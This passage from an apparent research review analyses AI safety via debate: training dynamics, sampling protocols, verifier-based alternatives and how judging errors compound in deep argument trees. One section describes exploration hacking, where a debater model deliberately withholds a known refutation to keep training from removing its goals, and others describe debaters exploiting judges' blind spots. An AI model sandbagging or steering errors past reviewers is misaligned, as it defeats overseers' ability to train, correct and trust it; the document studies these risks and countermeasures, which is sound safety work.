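Optimists can reply that debate has more structure than the hardness results assume. Average payoffs are linear in the probabilities with which a player uses each strategy, which is why Bob would gain at once in the toy game by checking thoroughly on one question in a hundred. The debaters therefore have no bad local equilibria when described by their probabilities instead of their weights, a property researchers call *hidden convexity*.

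In the example of the missing refutation, small changes in weights barely change the probabilities. Bob's payoff is linear in p, but the formula that converts log-odds into probabilities is almost flat near zero. One of the update rules covered by Mertikopoulos and colleagues would avoid this problem by adding each strategy's payoff directly to its log-odds. With a step size of 0.1, it would raise Bob's probability of giving the refutation from one in a million to one half in about 140 steps. However, he would have to know what the refutation earns, and he can't learn that from debates in which he never gives it.

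Another hope rests on *overparameterised* networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. In ordinary training, such networks seldom get stuck at poor solutions, apparently because some small change to the weights nearly always improves them. If the same were true of Bob, each of his local best replies to a given Alice would also be a global best reply. Jin and colleagues prove that, in that case, a global minimax point is also a local minimax point if Bob's payoff curves downward in every direction around each peak.

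Large networks are likely to violate this last condition, because many settings of their weights produce the same behaviour, which leaves the payoff flat in some directions. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, find that gradient algorithms can converge to minimax points in the non-degenerate case but often fail in general. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that training can stop at the right solution, and training may still stop at another. Extra weights might let Bob move gradually from one line of attack to another, but he still wouldn't be rewarded for an argument he never makes.

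### Getting Bob to try the refutation

An *entropy bonus* rewards Bob for keeping his choices unpredictable, as measured by their entropy, a standard measure of randomness. Suppose he receives 0.1 times the entropy of his choice on top of his usual reward. His gradient at a probability of one in a million rises only to about 2.4 millionths, because the bonus acts through the same nearly flat formula. He would still need millions of steps.

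Forcing Bob to experiment works better if the developer has a rough idea of what the refutation is. If it is one of 1,000 standard challenges and Bob picks among them at random in a tenth of his debates, he gives it on average once in 10,000 debates, a hundred times as often as before. But if the refutation is a specific chain of reasoning about an unfamiliar subject, the developer has no such list, and almost all random variations on Bob's usual arguments will be useless.

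The most promising reply is that Bob already has some skill when debate training begins. Buhl and colleagues assume that training starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned many ways to criticise an argument. If such a Bob gives the refutation in 1% of debates at first, he needs about 1,100 gradient steps to give it in half of them, compared with ten million before. He passes 5%, where Alice starts to gain from honesty, after about 830 steps. A developer might see the whole process within a short training run.

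This depends on the pretrained model finding a refutation often enough for every lie Alice might tell. Suppose she can choose among 1,000 false answers. Bob refutes 999 of them in half of his debates, but refutes the last in only one debate in a million. Training will steer Alice toward that last answer, so Bob's average skill at the start is a poor predictor of where the pair will end up. Alice usually starts from the same pretrained model as Bob, with the same blind spots. The risk is greatest for arguments that go beyond what people have written about, which are the ones debate is supposed to help people judge.

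### A Bob who avoids the refutation

Bob might also know the refutation but withhold it, which would be exploration hacking. A model might do this to protect goals that training would remove if it debated honestly.

Training reinforces only what a model actually does. Suppose Bob could give the refutation in half of his debates but gives it in one in a million. His gradient is again about one millionth, and his reward curve is identical to that of a Bob who has never thought of the refutation. He can hold training at the same poor point for as long as he withholds it. Better steps and a bigger network don't change this, and a more capable pretrained model may be better at recognising which arguments to avoid.

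But Bob has to withhold the refutation very consistently. If he gives it in one debate in 100, his gradient is about 0.01 and training makes the refutation a habit within roughly 1,100 steps, as it would for an honest Bob who started at 1%. A model would therefore have to recognise nearly every debate in which the argument might come up, and hold back each time.

Because the reward curve looks the same for both Bobs, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need new techniques for examining the model's internals. They suggest using interpretability research to predict whether training levelled off because the model reached equilibrium or because it failed to explore. They also suggest studying how a network responds to small disturbances, to identify additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on its reward. If a few examples of a certain kind of refutation would raise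 Bob's reward sharply, he has stopped well short of his best reply.

Changes to training or to the debate might prevent the problem instead. AISI asks whether an entropy bonus, or a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, could stop exploration hacking without slowing learning much. In its list of problems in complexity theory, AISI also calls for a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. One idea is to let debaters propose extensions to solutions that are correct but not the best available.

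## The view that the rules should ask less of the players

In prover-estimator debate, a good strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it, and UK AISI points out that Bob needs more computing power than Alice. UK AISI lists finding protocols that lead to honest play when the players have less computing power as an open problem. One way to do this is to change the game so that Bob's good strategy is short enough to write down and training no longer has to find it.

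Li and colleagues offer such a protocol for the same class of problems. In it, Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't estimate probabilities or need to know which of her sub-claims are false.

### The protocol, level by level

Alice opens with a yes-or-no answer. As before, everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for deciding a claim from its sub-claims. Each of the d levels has three steps:

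1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. When the rule is applied to these answers, it must give the answer she has already given for the current claim. Otherwise she loses at once.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above the permitted limit ρ, she loses at once.
3. If she passes, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

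After the last level, the judge rules on the one claim that remains, and Alice wins if the ruling matches her answer.

### The linear program and its dual

Bob's calculation uses *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same quantity as the stability ρ of prover-estimator debate. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims such that reversing Alice's answers on exactly that set would change the result. If her claim is false, the sub-claims she has lied about form such a block. The sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which assigns a weight w to each sensitive block B:

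maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,
subject to w_B ≥ 0, and, for every sub-claim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i.

If we divide the weights by their total, they become probabilities that Alice can use to hide her lies. She draws one block at random and lies about everything in it, so each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1 divided by the total. When the total is high, any given sub-claim is unlikely to be false.

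Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t to each sub-claim:

minimise Σ t_i over all sub-claims i,
subject to t_i ≥ 0, and, for every sensitive block B, Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in B.

Bob solves the dual. If the total is at most ρ, he picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the total.

Suppose the claim that a drug works holds if a certain dataset is genuine and a majority of nine studies support the claim. Alice says that the dataset is genuine and that six of the nine studies support the claim. Reversing her answer on the dataset, or on any two of the six studies, would overturn her result. The best dual weights are 1 for the dataset and ½ for each of the six studies, for a total of 4. Alice's best hiding plan has the same total, with a weight of 1 on the dataset and 1/5 on each of the 15 pairs of studies. Bob therefore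 checks the dataset with probability 1/4 and each favourable study with probability 1/8. If the claim is false, he checks a false answer at least a quarter of the time. If he picked evenly among the ten sub-claims, he would find a fake dataset only one time in ten.

The two programs are the two sides of a small zero-sum game in which Alice hides lies and Bob looks for them. In the previous section's example of such a game, one of two sub-claims had a flaw, and gradient training made the players circle the equilibrium. For that game, the dual gives both sub-claims a weight of 1, so Bob goes straight to the equilibrium and picks each sub-claim half the time.

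The dual has a constraint for every sensitive block, and a rule on 30 sub-claims could have up to a billion such blocks. Votes are easy to handle because all the sub-claims on the same side get the same weight. An arbitrary rule could be too hard for Bob to handle, and Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple.

### Why Bob catches a wrong answer

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. Reversing her answers on B gives the correct answers to all the sub-claims, and the rule turns those into the correct result, which differs from hers. So B is a non-empty sensitive block.

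Bob doesn't know B. But his weights add up to at least 1 on every sensitive block and to at most ρ overall, so

P(Bob picks a sub-claim in B) = (Σ t_i over B) / (Σ t_i over all sub-claims) ≥ 1/ρ.

When he does, Alice enters the next level committed to another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. The bound holds whatever has happened earlier in the debate, so she can't escape it by adapting. After d levels she is defending a wrong answer in front of the judge with probability at least (1/ρ)^d, and if she fails a check on the way she just loses sooner. Therefore

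P(Alice loses) ≥ ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, about 100 times what purely random challenges can guarantee with ten sub-claims per level.

Alice gains nothing by obfuscating, because the proof holds however hard the flaw is to find. But the proof depends on the rule for accepting splits. If the rule accepts a split in which every sub-claim is true and the claim is still false, B is empty and Bob has nothing to find. A vote among published papers has this weakness if studies that found no effect were never published. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that a split is valid, and they let the rule reject correct splits that are hard to verify.

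### What dominance means here

Li and colleagues claim two advances over prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters rather than only a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than only on average.

Dominance is easiest to see for Alice. If she has a stable argument and answers every sub-claim correctly, she wins every debate however Bob plays, so she can't do better by lying. A careless Bob lets her lie without penalty, but she gains nothing by it, unlike in the toy game from the first section.

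For Bob, sampling as the linear program prescribes is not dominant in a single debate. If Alice always lied in the same place, a Bob who went straight there would win every time, while one who sampled would win only some debates. Sampling does give Bob the best result he can guarantee without knowing anything about Alice's play. It becomes dominant, or very nearly so, when the players repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d times, because a Bob who samples then wins almost surely and has almost nothing to gain by switching strategies.

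If Bob were trained on rewards from single debates, he would learn to look where the current Alice tends to lie, Alice would learn to lie elsewhere, and they could end up cycling again. The simplest solution is to leave Bob untrained. Li and colleagues describe him as an AI, but in the proof he only makes a calculation and a random draw, which a short program can do. Training Alice is then ordinary reward maximisation against a fixed opponent. She can still get stuck at a poor local optimum, but the hardness results for two-player training no longer apply.

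A fixed Bob also simplifies the safety case. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Here Bob catches each wrong answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), so if Alice errs on a share γ of questions, she loses at least γρ^(−d) of her debates. Turned around, this gives

γ ≤ ρ^d × (the share of debates that Alice loses),

and it holds whether or not she is anywhere near equilibrium. To show that γ is below 5% when ρ = 4 and d = 5, a developer has to show that she loses fewer than one debate in about 20,000. A run of 61,000 debates without a loss would do that with 95% confidence. For prover-estimator debate at the same depth, measuring the slack could take as many as 170 billion.

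### A lie still costs very little

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a wrong answer in a single debate may lower Alice's payoff by only ρ^(−d), which is then the payoff gap Δ. With c and η at zero, the general inequality becomes γ ≤ 2αρ^d. At ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound guarantees an error rate below 5% only if the slack is below 0.000024. That limit is still tiny, though it is ten times what the prover-estimator theorem allows at that depth. Replacing Bob with a program doubles the allowed slack, because only Alice can then play suboptimally.

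The small gap also makes learning slow. With the step size of 0.1 used in the previous section, an Alice who lies on half of all questions would need about 250 gradient steps to reach 5% if each lie lowered her score by a full point. If each lie lowers it by only 1/1,024 of a point, she needs about 250,000 steps, even with exact gradients.

Noise in the rulings is a bigger problem. The proof defines the judge's answers as correct. If real judges wrongly rule against an honest Alice in one debate out of 100, honesty carries an expected penalty of c = 0.01, ten times the minimum penalty for a lie. The inequality then places no limit on her error rate. Counting her losses doesn't help either, since she would lose at least 1% of debates without lying.

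Dominance also fails on questions where the truth has no stable argument. In the earlier vote, where 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice loses at once if she reports this honestly. If she says that 66 papers support it, the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, and she passes a limit of 4. Sixteen of those 66 answers are lies, so Bob picks one of them 24% of the time, and even then she may defend it successfully at a lower level. She therefore does better by exaggerating than by telling the truth. The payoffs also barely favour the right conclusion. If only 49 papers supported the claim, it would be false, but the same exaggeration would take 17 lies and Bob would pick one of them 26% of the time.

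In prover-estimator debate, Alice can say "about right" when she can't defend an answer, and lose little. A similar option here would let her decline a question and receive slightly less than she would for a win. If the difference were less than ρ^(−d), she would prefer declining to giving a wrong answer, but she could then decline every question and lose almost nothing.

The guarantee for each question means Bob can't neglect rare, dangerous ones, but Alice can still lie on them. If she lies on one question in 10,000, her average payoff may fall by as little as one ten-millionth. The guarantee is more useful after training, because a developer can repeat the debate on one critical question and draw a conclusion about that answer without assuming anything about how Alice learned to play.

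### Why a better protocol can't catch many more lies

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge is a black box, meaning that the players can learn about rulings only by asking for them. To make the result as general as possible, they assume that Bob is honest and merge him with the judge into a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree of claims and can talk to Alice without limit, but it can ask for only m rulings.

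The proof starts from a world in which Alice's answer is right and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. By the first linear program, there is a random set of rulings at the bottom of the tree such that reversing all of them would overturn her answer, and each ruling is in the set with probability at most ρ^(−d). So, whichever rulings the checker tends to ask for, there is an overturning set from which it asks for a ruling with probability at most mρ^(−d). Reversing the rulings in that set produces a second world, in which Alice's answer is wrong. The checker can't tell the two worlds apart unless it asks for a ruling in the set, so its probability of accepting her answer differs between them by at most mρ^(−d).

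With ρ = 4 and five levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time in both worlds needs at least 0.9 × 1,024, or about 920, rulings. With one ruling, the two chances can differ by at most 1/1,024, which is the difference that a single debate with the sampling Bob guarantees.

The result assumes that every claim at the bottom of the tree is different. If they were all the same claim, one ruling would settle them all. Real claims often fall in between, since a judge who accepts one step of a calculation will probably accept a similar one.

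The bound also counts both the rulings a person makes and those Bob looks up for himself. If Bob could predict the judge accurately, he might search thousands of predicted rulings and then show a person one false claim. Li and colleagues mention that doubly-efficient debate already needs only one human ruling, but its running time grows with the number of claims in the tree, q^d. They leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could lead to a better protocol. Another way around the bound would be to examine how the judge produces rulings instead of treating the judge as a black box, as classical proof systems do with ordinary computations. They find this implausible for human judgment because it would require something like reading the code that produces a person's rulings.

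### Dropping the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove Bob. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. In their protocols, Alice has to convince a *verifier*, a program that can ask a person or a database a limited number of questions.

Computer scientists have studied proofs with a single prover since the 1980s, and these proofs can cover every problem in PSPACE. But they work for computations in which every step has a precise mathematical description. When a step uses a person's answer, the verifier has no such description of that step. A proof system *relativizes* if it still works for computations that consult an outside source like this, called an oracle.

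No efficient system of this kind can cover everything. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove this for the random oracle model, in which everyone can query a function with random outputs. Their paper, *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, shows that no succinct argument, meaning one that is short and quick to check, can handle computations that query the function. The intuition, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if the result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. Fragile arguments cause the same problem in debate.

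Chen and colleagues therefore look at two special cases. In the first, the computation is *ε-robust*, which means that its result stays the same if at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their most economical protocol for this case has three steps:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, after which she can't change any entry unnoticed.
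2. She proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the computation accepts if the recorded answers are right. This takes no questions to the oracle.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the real oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

If more than a share ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the random picks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If fewer are wrong, robustness makes the result right anyway. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 rulings, regardless of the record's length.

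The resources that the four protocols need, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, are as follows. ℓ is the number of questions to the oracle, h is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and n is the length of the input.

| Computation | Which provers can't cheat | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | All | 1/ε | εℓh + 1/ε + n |
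| Robust, questions come in s successive stages | All | s/ε | s(εℓh + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with cryptography | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 | n |

Without cryptography, the verifier's work still grows with the length of the record, though only in proportion to a fraction ε of it. When questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest Alice could also wait to see which entries the verifier requests and then choose among several nearly correct records. She therefore has to send a checksum for each stage at the start, which limits her to one nearly correct record.

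A wrong answer now fails at least 86% of the time, apart from the negligible chance that Alice breaks the cryptography. The error rate therefore stays below 5% as long as her slack is under about 0.043, nearly 900 times the slack that the sampling Bob allows at five levels. Most of this difference comes from asking for more rulings at once. An ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε, so a computation as sensitive as the five-level tree could be robust only up to about 1 error in 1,024, and the verifier would need at least 2,048 rulings. With that many debates, the sampling Bob would also catch about 86% of wrong answers. Random picks can even be worse than Bob's weighted ones. In the drug example, one false answer in ten overturns the result, although the sensitivity is only 4.

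The second case does get around the lower bound, because the oracle is no longer a black box. Its answers follow a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point and uses one query to check whether the two polynomials match there. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so if any recorded answer is wrong, this check will almost certainly expose it.

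But a random point of the field does not normally correspond to a question you could ask a person. For a database, a standard construction defines values at these extra points, but someone the verifier trusts has to compute them, which generally means processing the whole database. Nobody has shown that human judgment follows a low-degree polynomial.

### What Alice still has to learn

If a program replaces Bob, or there is no Bob, a developer no longer has to show that Bob is close to his best reply or that two learners have settled. Bob also can't withhold a refutation on purpose. Alice may still stop improving too early, or hold back, but her wrong answers are equally likely to fail whatever the reason for them.

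She has to do the rest of the learning. In the debate protocol, she has to find stable splits and answer all q sub-claims correctly at each level. The poor splits in Guan and Hou's trial suggest that this may be hard to learn from wins and losses alone.

A single prover has to carry out the entire computation, including every question to the oracle. If the oracle is a person, Alice must in practice predict most of the answers, and her error rate must be far below the robustness level. With ε = 1%, an honest Alice who mispredicts one answer in 100 would fail the 200 spot checks 87% of the time, even though her result might be right. To fail only 2% of the time, she could make only about one mistake in 10,000 answers. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would need more rulings to tell an honest record from a dishonest one.

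Chen and colleagues propose experiments as a next step to find out which oversight tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols run efficiently in practice. They also point out that their verifier needs a description of the computation, a limitation that more training would not fix. For many of the tasks that people want to hand to an AI, such as a research project, nobody can write down in advance which questions would settle whether the work is good. Debate requires less here, because Alice proposes each split as she goes and people only have to check that it makes sense.

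## How errors at single steps grow in deep trees of argument

A debate follows one path down a tree of claims, and an error can occur at every level. The optimistic view of debate holds only if small errors at single steps stay small overall. This depends partly on whether the error is a bad move by a player or a wrong answer to a claim, and even more on who decides where the error occurs.

### Slips by the players

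Suppose both players can see everything said so far. Let V be the payoff that Bob would get if both sides played perfectly from the current position onwards. Alice's moves can't lower V, because it already assumes that she makes her best move, and a fair random draw leaves it the same on average. Only Bob's own moves can lower it. If each of his n moves lowers V by at most δ on average, the total fall is at most nδ. At the end of the debate V is simply his payoff, so whatever Alice does,

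Bob's payoff ≥ (V at the start) − nδ.

His exploitability is therefore at most nδ. If Alice is equally careful over n moves of her own, neither player can gain more than 2nδ by switching strategy, so their strategies form a 2nδ-approximate equilibrium.

A simple protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives an example. Alice claims that a long calculation produces a certain result, and she states what the calculation looks like halfway through. Bob says whether she is wrong about the first half or the second. They repeat this with the half he picked until a single step remains, which the judge checks. A calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Bob can rerun the calculation, so he doesn't have to guess, but suppose he still picks the wrong half with probability δ = 0.02 in each round. Once he has picked a half that Alice described correctly, she can defend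 it truthfully and win. His chance of exposing a false result over d rounds is

(1 − δ)^d = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

He loses 33 debates in 100, which is within the limit of nδ = 40%. To win 95% of debates, he could slip in only about one round in 400.

| Bob's chance of choosing correctly at each level | 5 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
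| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

The bottom row shows a Bob who guesses between two sub-claims, as an obfuscated argument forces him to do. With q sub-claims per claim, his chance of following a single flaw to the bottom is q^(−d), or one divided by the number of claims at the bottom. If there are a million claims at the bottom, his chance is one in a million whether Alice arranges them in 20 levels with two sub-claims per claim or six levels with ten. A Bob who errs at only 2% of steps does better in the shallower tree, with an 89% chance instead of 67%, as long as choosing among ten sub-claims is no harder for him than choosing between two.

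A 2% slip rate measured on ordinary splits is not enough to set δ in the nδ bound, because δ has to cover every position Alice could create. If she finds a kind of split on which he slips 20% of the time and uses it at all 20 levels, he exposes her about 1% of the time.

Honest players also make mistakes. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob samples one of Alice's answers at each level. If an honest Alice gets one sub-claim in 1,000 wrong by accident, Bob will land on one of her mistakes in about 0.5% of five-level debates. This rate grows only in proportion to the depth, but with ρ = 4 the guaranteed penalty for a lie has already shrunk to 0.1% at five levels, so she can be penalized five times as much for honest mistakes as for lying.

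One way to keep errors from building up is to score each statement separately. A rule discussed in the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on debate as a chain of claims and refutations, gives a debater 1 point for a convincing argument and takes 1 point away if the opponent refutes it. A debater who has run out of honest arguments then does better by lying than by conceding if there is any chance that the opponent will miss the refutation, because a refuted lie loses nothing overall. The essay proposes a penalty of 2 points, so that a debater gains on average from lying only if the opponent misses more than half of the lies. This tolerates many errors, but the game is no longer zero-sum. A commenter points out that the opponent might concede to a lie for fear that the liar would answer an honest refutation with another lie.

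### Wrong answers at the bottom of the tree

Even perfect debaters depend on the judges' rulings at the bottom of the tree. Real judges make mistakes, and the tree passes them upwards.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a limit on how fast errors can grow in the tree. Each level multiplies them by at most ρ, so over d levels

error at the top ≤ ρ^d × error at the bottom.

With ρ = 4, five levels and judges who are wrong about one bottom claim in 1,000, the limit is 1,024 × 0.001 = 1.024, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

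The limit covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, and other arrangements can be harmless. Take a tree in which every claim rests on a majority vote of three sub-claims, all of them true. If each sub-claim independently has a probability e of being judged wrongly, the vote fails when at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability

3e² − 2e³.

An error rate of 10% at the bottom becomes 2.8% one level up, 0.23% after two levels and 0.0016% after three. After six levels it is less than one in 10³⁴.

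To overturn the top claim, an adversary that chooses which rulings are wrong needs to overturn only two of the three claims below it, two of the three below each of those, and so on. In a tree of six levels, this takes 2⁶ = 64 of the 729 bottom claims, or 8.8%. The tree has slightly fewer errors than before but now gives the wrong answer every time.

Even independent errors can grow from level to level when votes are close. If every claim is decided by a vote of three sub-claims, two that agree with it and one that doesn't, an error rate of 10% grows to 17%, 27% and 36% over three levels and approaches 50%. Arguments that need every step to be right are also fragile. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of error, at least one is wrong 63% of the time. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" contrasts the mean of a poll's answers with their XOR, which records whether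 the number of people who said yes is odd. Errors in a few answers barely change the mean, but a single error reverses the XOR. In a poll of 1,000 people, an independent 0.1% chance of error in each answer would make the XOR wrong about 43% of the time.

Independent, random errors can be a poor model of a tired or careless judge in debate, because the debaters write the tree. Suppose judges reliably accept one false statement in 1,000, with no pattern to which ones they accept. An Alice who can predict their rulings and tries 5,000 wordings of a false claim will find one that they accept more than 99% of the time. Although the judges' errors are random, Alice chooses which ones affect the debate. A talk on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists debaters who exploit such questions as a problem for future work. The paper asks whether debate can cope with wrong rulings on any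 subset of questions up to a limited size, and separately on a random subset. In the six-level tree of votes, an adversary who chose which 9% of rulings were wrong could make the final result wrong, though the same number of random errors would be harmless.

In *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025), Irving asks that a debate remain safe when judges' answers are systematically wrong as well as when they are noisy, because sampling more answers removes only the noise.

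### What noisy machines and game programs teach

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI debate. John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine can be reliable if all its parts sometimes fail. His basic method is to run three copies of a computation and pass their outputs through a component that takes the majority. This component can fail too. If it does so with probability f, independently of everything else, an input error of e becomes

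f + (1 − 2f)(3e² − 2e³).

With f = 1%, an initial error of 10% falls to 3.7%, then 1.4%, and settles at about 1.03%. The machine can't be more reliable than its last component, but its error doesn't keep growing with depth. This works only if f is below 1/6; above that, the error drifts towards 50%.

In a debate, a program can take the majority without mistakes, but people might misjudge whether the sub-claims support the claim. If they wrongly accept 1% of splits, the error rate could not fall below about 1%, however much evidence Alice adds at the bottom, and this minimum would be higher if the mistakes were not independent. Von Neumann also had an advantage over a developer who uses debate, because his machines had no components that failed deliberately at the worst moment. AISI lists as an open problem whether threshold theorems like his, which show how to make unstable computations stable,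 have counterparts for arguments in natural language.

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Peleg, Raghavan and Upfal, 1994) examines how many questions an algorithm must ask to be reliable when each answer is wrong with some fixed probability, independently of the rest. The obvious way to reduce errors is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. For the Bob who slips in 2% of rounds, three independent tries per round reduce his error rate to 0.12%, which raises his chance of success over 20 rounds from 67% to 98%.

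The same remedy works for judges, and Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, asking 15 people per step gives about a 97% chance of getting all 1,000 steps of a fragile argument right. With 29 people per step, the chance is slightly higher even for a million steps. The number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the argument's length. Feige and colleagues prove that this extra factor is unavoidable for some problems, including determining whether an odd number of inputs are 1.

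Binary search can keep errors from compounding by going back. At each stage, the algorithm first checks whether the target is still inside the current range and, if it isn't, returns to the previous one. A mistake then lengthens the search instead of ruining it. A Bob allowed to do this, who moves in the right direction 90% of the time, would need about 25 moves on average to reach a flaw 20 levels down. Without going back, he would reach it only 12% of the time. The recursive protocols described so far don't let Bob withdraw a challenge, and allowing it may be an easy improvement where he can recognise that he has taken a wrong turn. It doesn't help a Bob who is guessing, because he can't tell when to go back. The protocol would also have to limit withdrawals, or a dishonest Bob could use them to stall.

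All these remedies fail against errors that repeat. If Bob misjudges the same 2% of splits every time, asking him about them again gives the same wrong answer.

A chess program looks some moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works backwards to choose a move, assuming that each side picks its best option. Around 1980, Dana Nau showed that looking further ahead in this way makes decisions worse on an infinite class of game trees, although people had taken for granted that it improves them. This result is now known as game-tree pathology.

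Suppose every position offers two moves, outcomes at the bottom are independent of each other, and 62% of positions at every level are wins for the player about to move. A program that misjudges 10% of the bottom positions will then misjudge 11.7% of positions one level up, 14.1% two levels up and 19.3% four levels up. The error rate grows because many of these positions have only one winning move, and misjudging that move usually reverses the verdict.

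Chess programs do improve when they search deeper. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau traced the difference between such games and those where deeper search hurts largely to whether neighbouring positions have similar values. Where a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions, one misjudged move rarely matters. Similarly, a longer debate isn't automatically better. Splitting a claim into sub-claims is safest when the sub-claims tend to be true or false together, as with many studies of a drug that really works, and the judges' mistakes about them are unrelated. If the sub-claims are mostly unrelated, close votes are common and more depth makes the final verdict less reliable.

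### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the main proposal of "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate", removes most of the steps at which errors could accumulate. Alice writes down every step of her argument in a transcript, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step by reading only the few entries it depends on. Honest debaters need little more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human rulings doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

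Bob now makes one choice instead of 20. If he has a 2% chance of overlooking the flawed step, he exposes a false result 98% of the time. In the idealised version, where every step is either right or wrong, a wrong answer loses the whole debate if Bob plays well, so the payoff gap Δ is 1 whatever the length. A strategic slack of 0.025 is enough to keep the error rate below 5%, which is about a thousand times the slack that the sampling protocol allows with ρ = 4 and five levels.

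But Bob has to read the whole transcript, which creates a new opportunity for error. Suppose it has a million steps and he wrongly flags one sound step in 10,000 because he mispredicts how a person would rule on it. He then has about 100 false alarms alongside the real flaw, and if he picks a flagged step at random, he finds the flaw about 1% of the time. Rechecking his list solves this only if the false alarms were random, rather than mistakes he would make again.

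Writing the transcript is the larger burden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in the earlier example of a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For a tree with ten sub-claims per claim and six levels, she would write out a million bottom claims, whereas a recursive debate would involve 60 sub-claims in total. Some conclusions may also have no argument of manageable length that people could check, even if an AI system can reach them quickly. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding these conclusions.

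The paper also has a version for judgements people disagree on. In its example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because its methods are flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 3/4. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge polls a sample of people and compares the result with it.

Writing out the whole argument protects a debate from Bob's slips along the path, but small errors can still accumulate. In an argument of T steps, changing each probability by about 1/T can change the final result substantially. The proof therefore assumes that the result is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no individual probability changes by more than x, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kx. K has the same role as ρ^d in a tree. It can be small for an average over many people, but as large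 as T for a fragile argument. Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, but the number of people to poll grows with K². With the constants in the published proof, a single disputed step would need about 20 million answers even when K = 1, though a tighter proof might need far fewer. Even ignoring these constants, the method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps.

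### Accidental and intentional errors

Stability protects a debate even when errors occur where they do the most damage, which might be more protection than it needs if a debater's remaining errors were accidental. The theorems for prover-estimator debate also assume everyone knows which points of an argument are unstable, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in natural language. AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than strategic ones, so it asks for a proof that weaker stability is enough if the aim is only to prevent intentional mistakes.

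Arithmetic gives this intuition some support. Suppose an argument passes through 20 unstable points, and Alice has a 0.1% chance of making an honest mistake at each. Honest mistakes then lead her to a wrong conclusion at most 2% of the time, which the developer may be able to tolerate. But an Alice who wants a particular wrong conclusion needs to lie at only one of the 20 points, and she can do so whenever she likes.

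A theorem would need a definition of an intentional mistake. AISI made a first suggestion for the related problem of proving a system honest rather than correct. Roughly, Alice counts as honest if no small program with access to her own abilities can tell her correct runs from her incorrect ones much better than chance. She can therefore be wrong and still count as honest if nothing she knows would reveal the error. AISI hopes that requiring only honesty could lower both the stability and the computing power that debate needs.

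Unintentional errors can still fall where the judge is likely to miss them, because training rewards whatever gets past the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. It predicts that optimisation will concentrate their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that shared weights and training data will make the errors more alike than those of different people. Alice, if trained this way, could meet AISI's definition of honesty and still make errors where an adversary would have put them. Weaker stability would be safe only if her errors were also unrelated to the judges' blind spots, which honesty alone doesn't ensure.

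## Whether no-regret learning can reach equilibrium in games as large as debate

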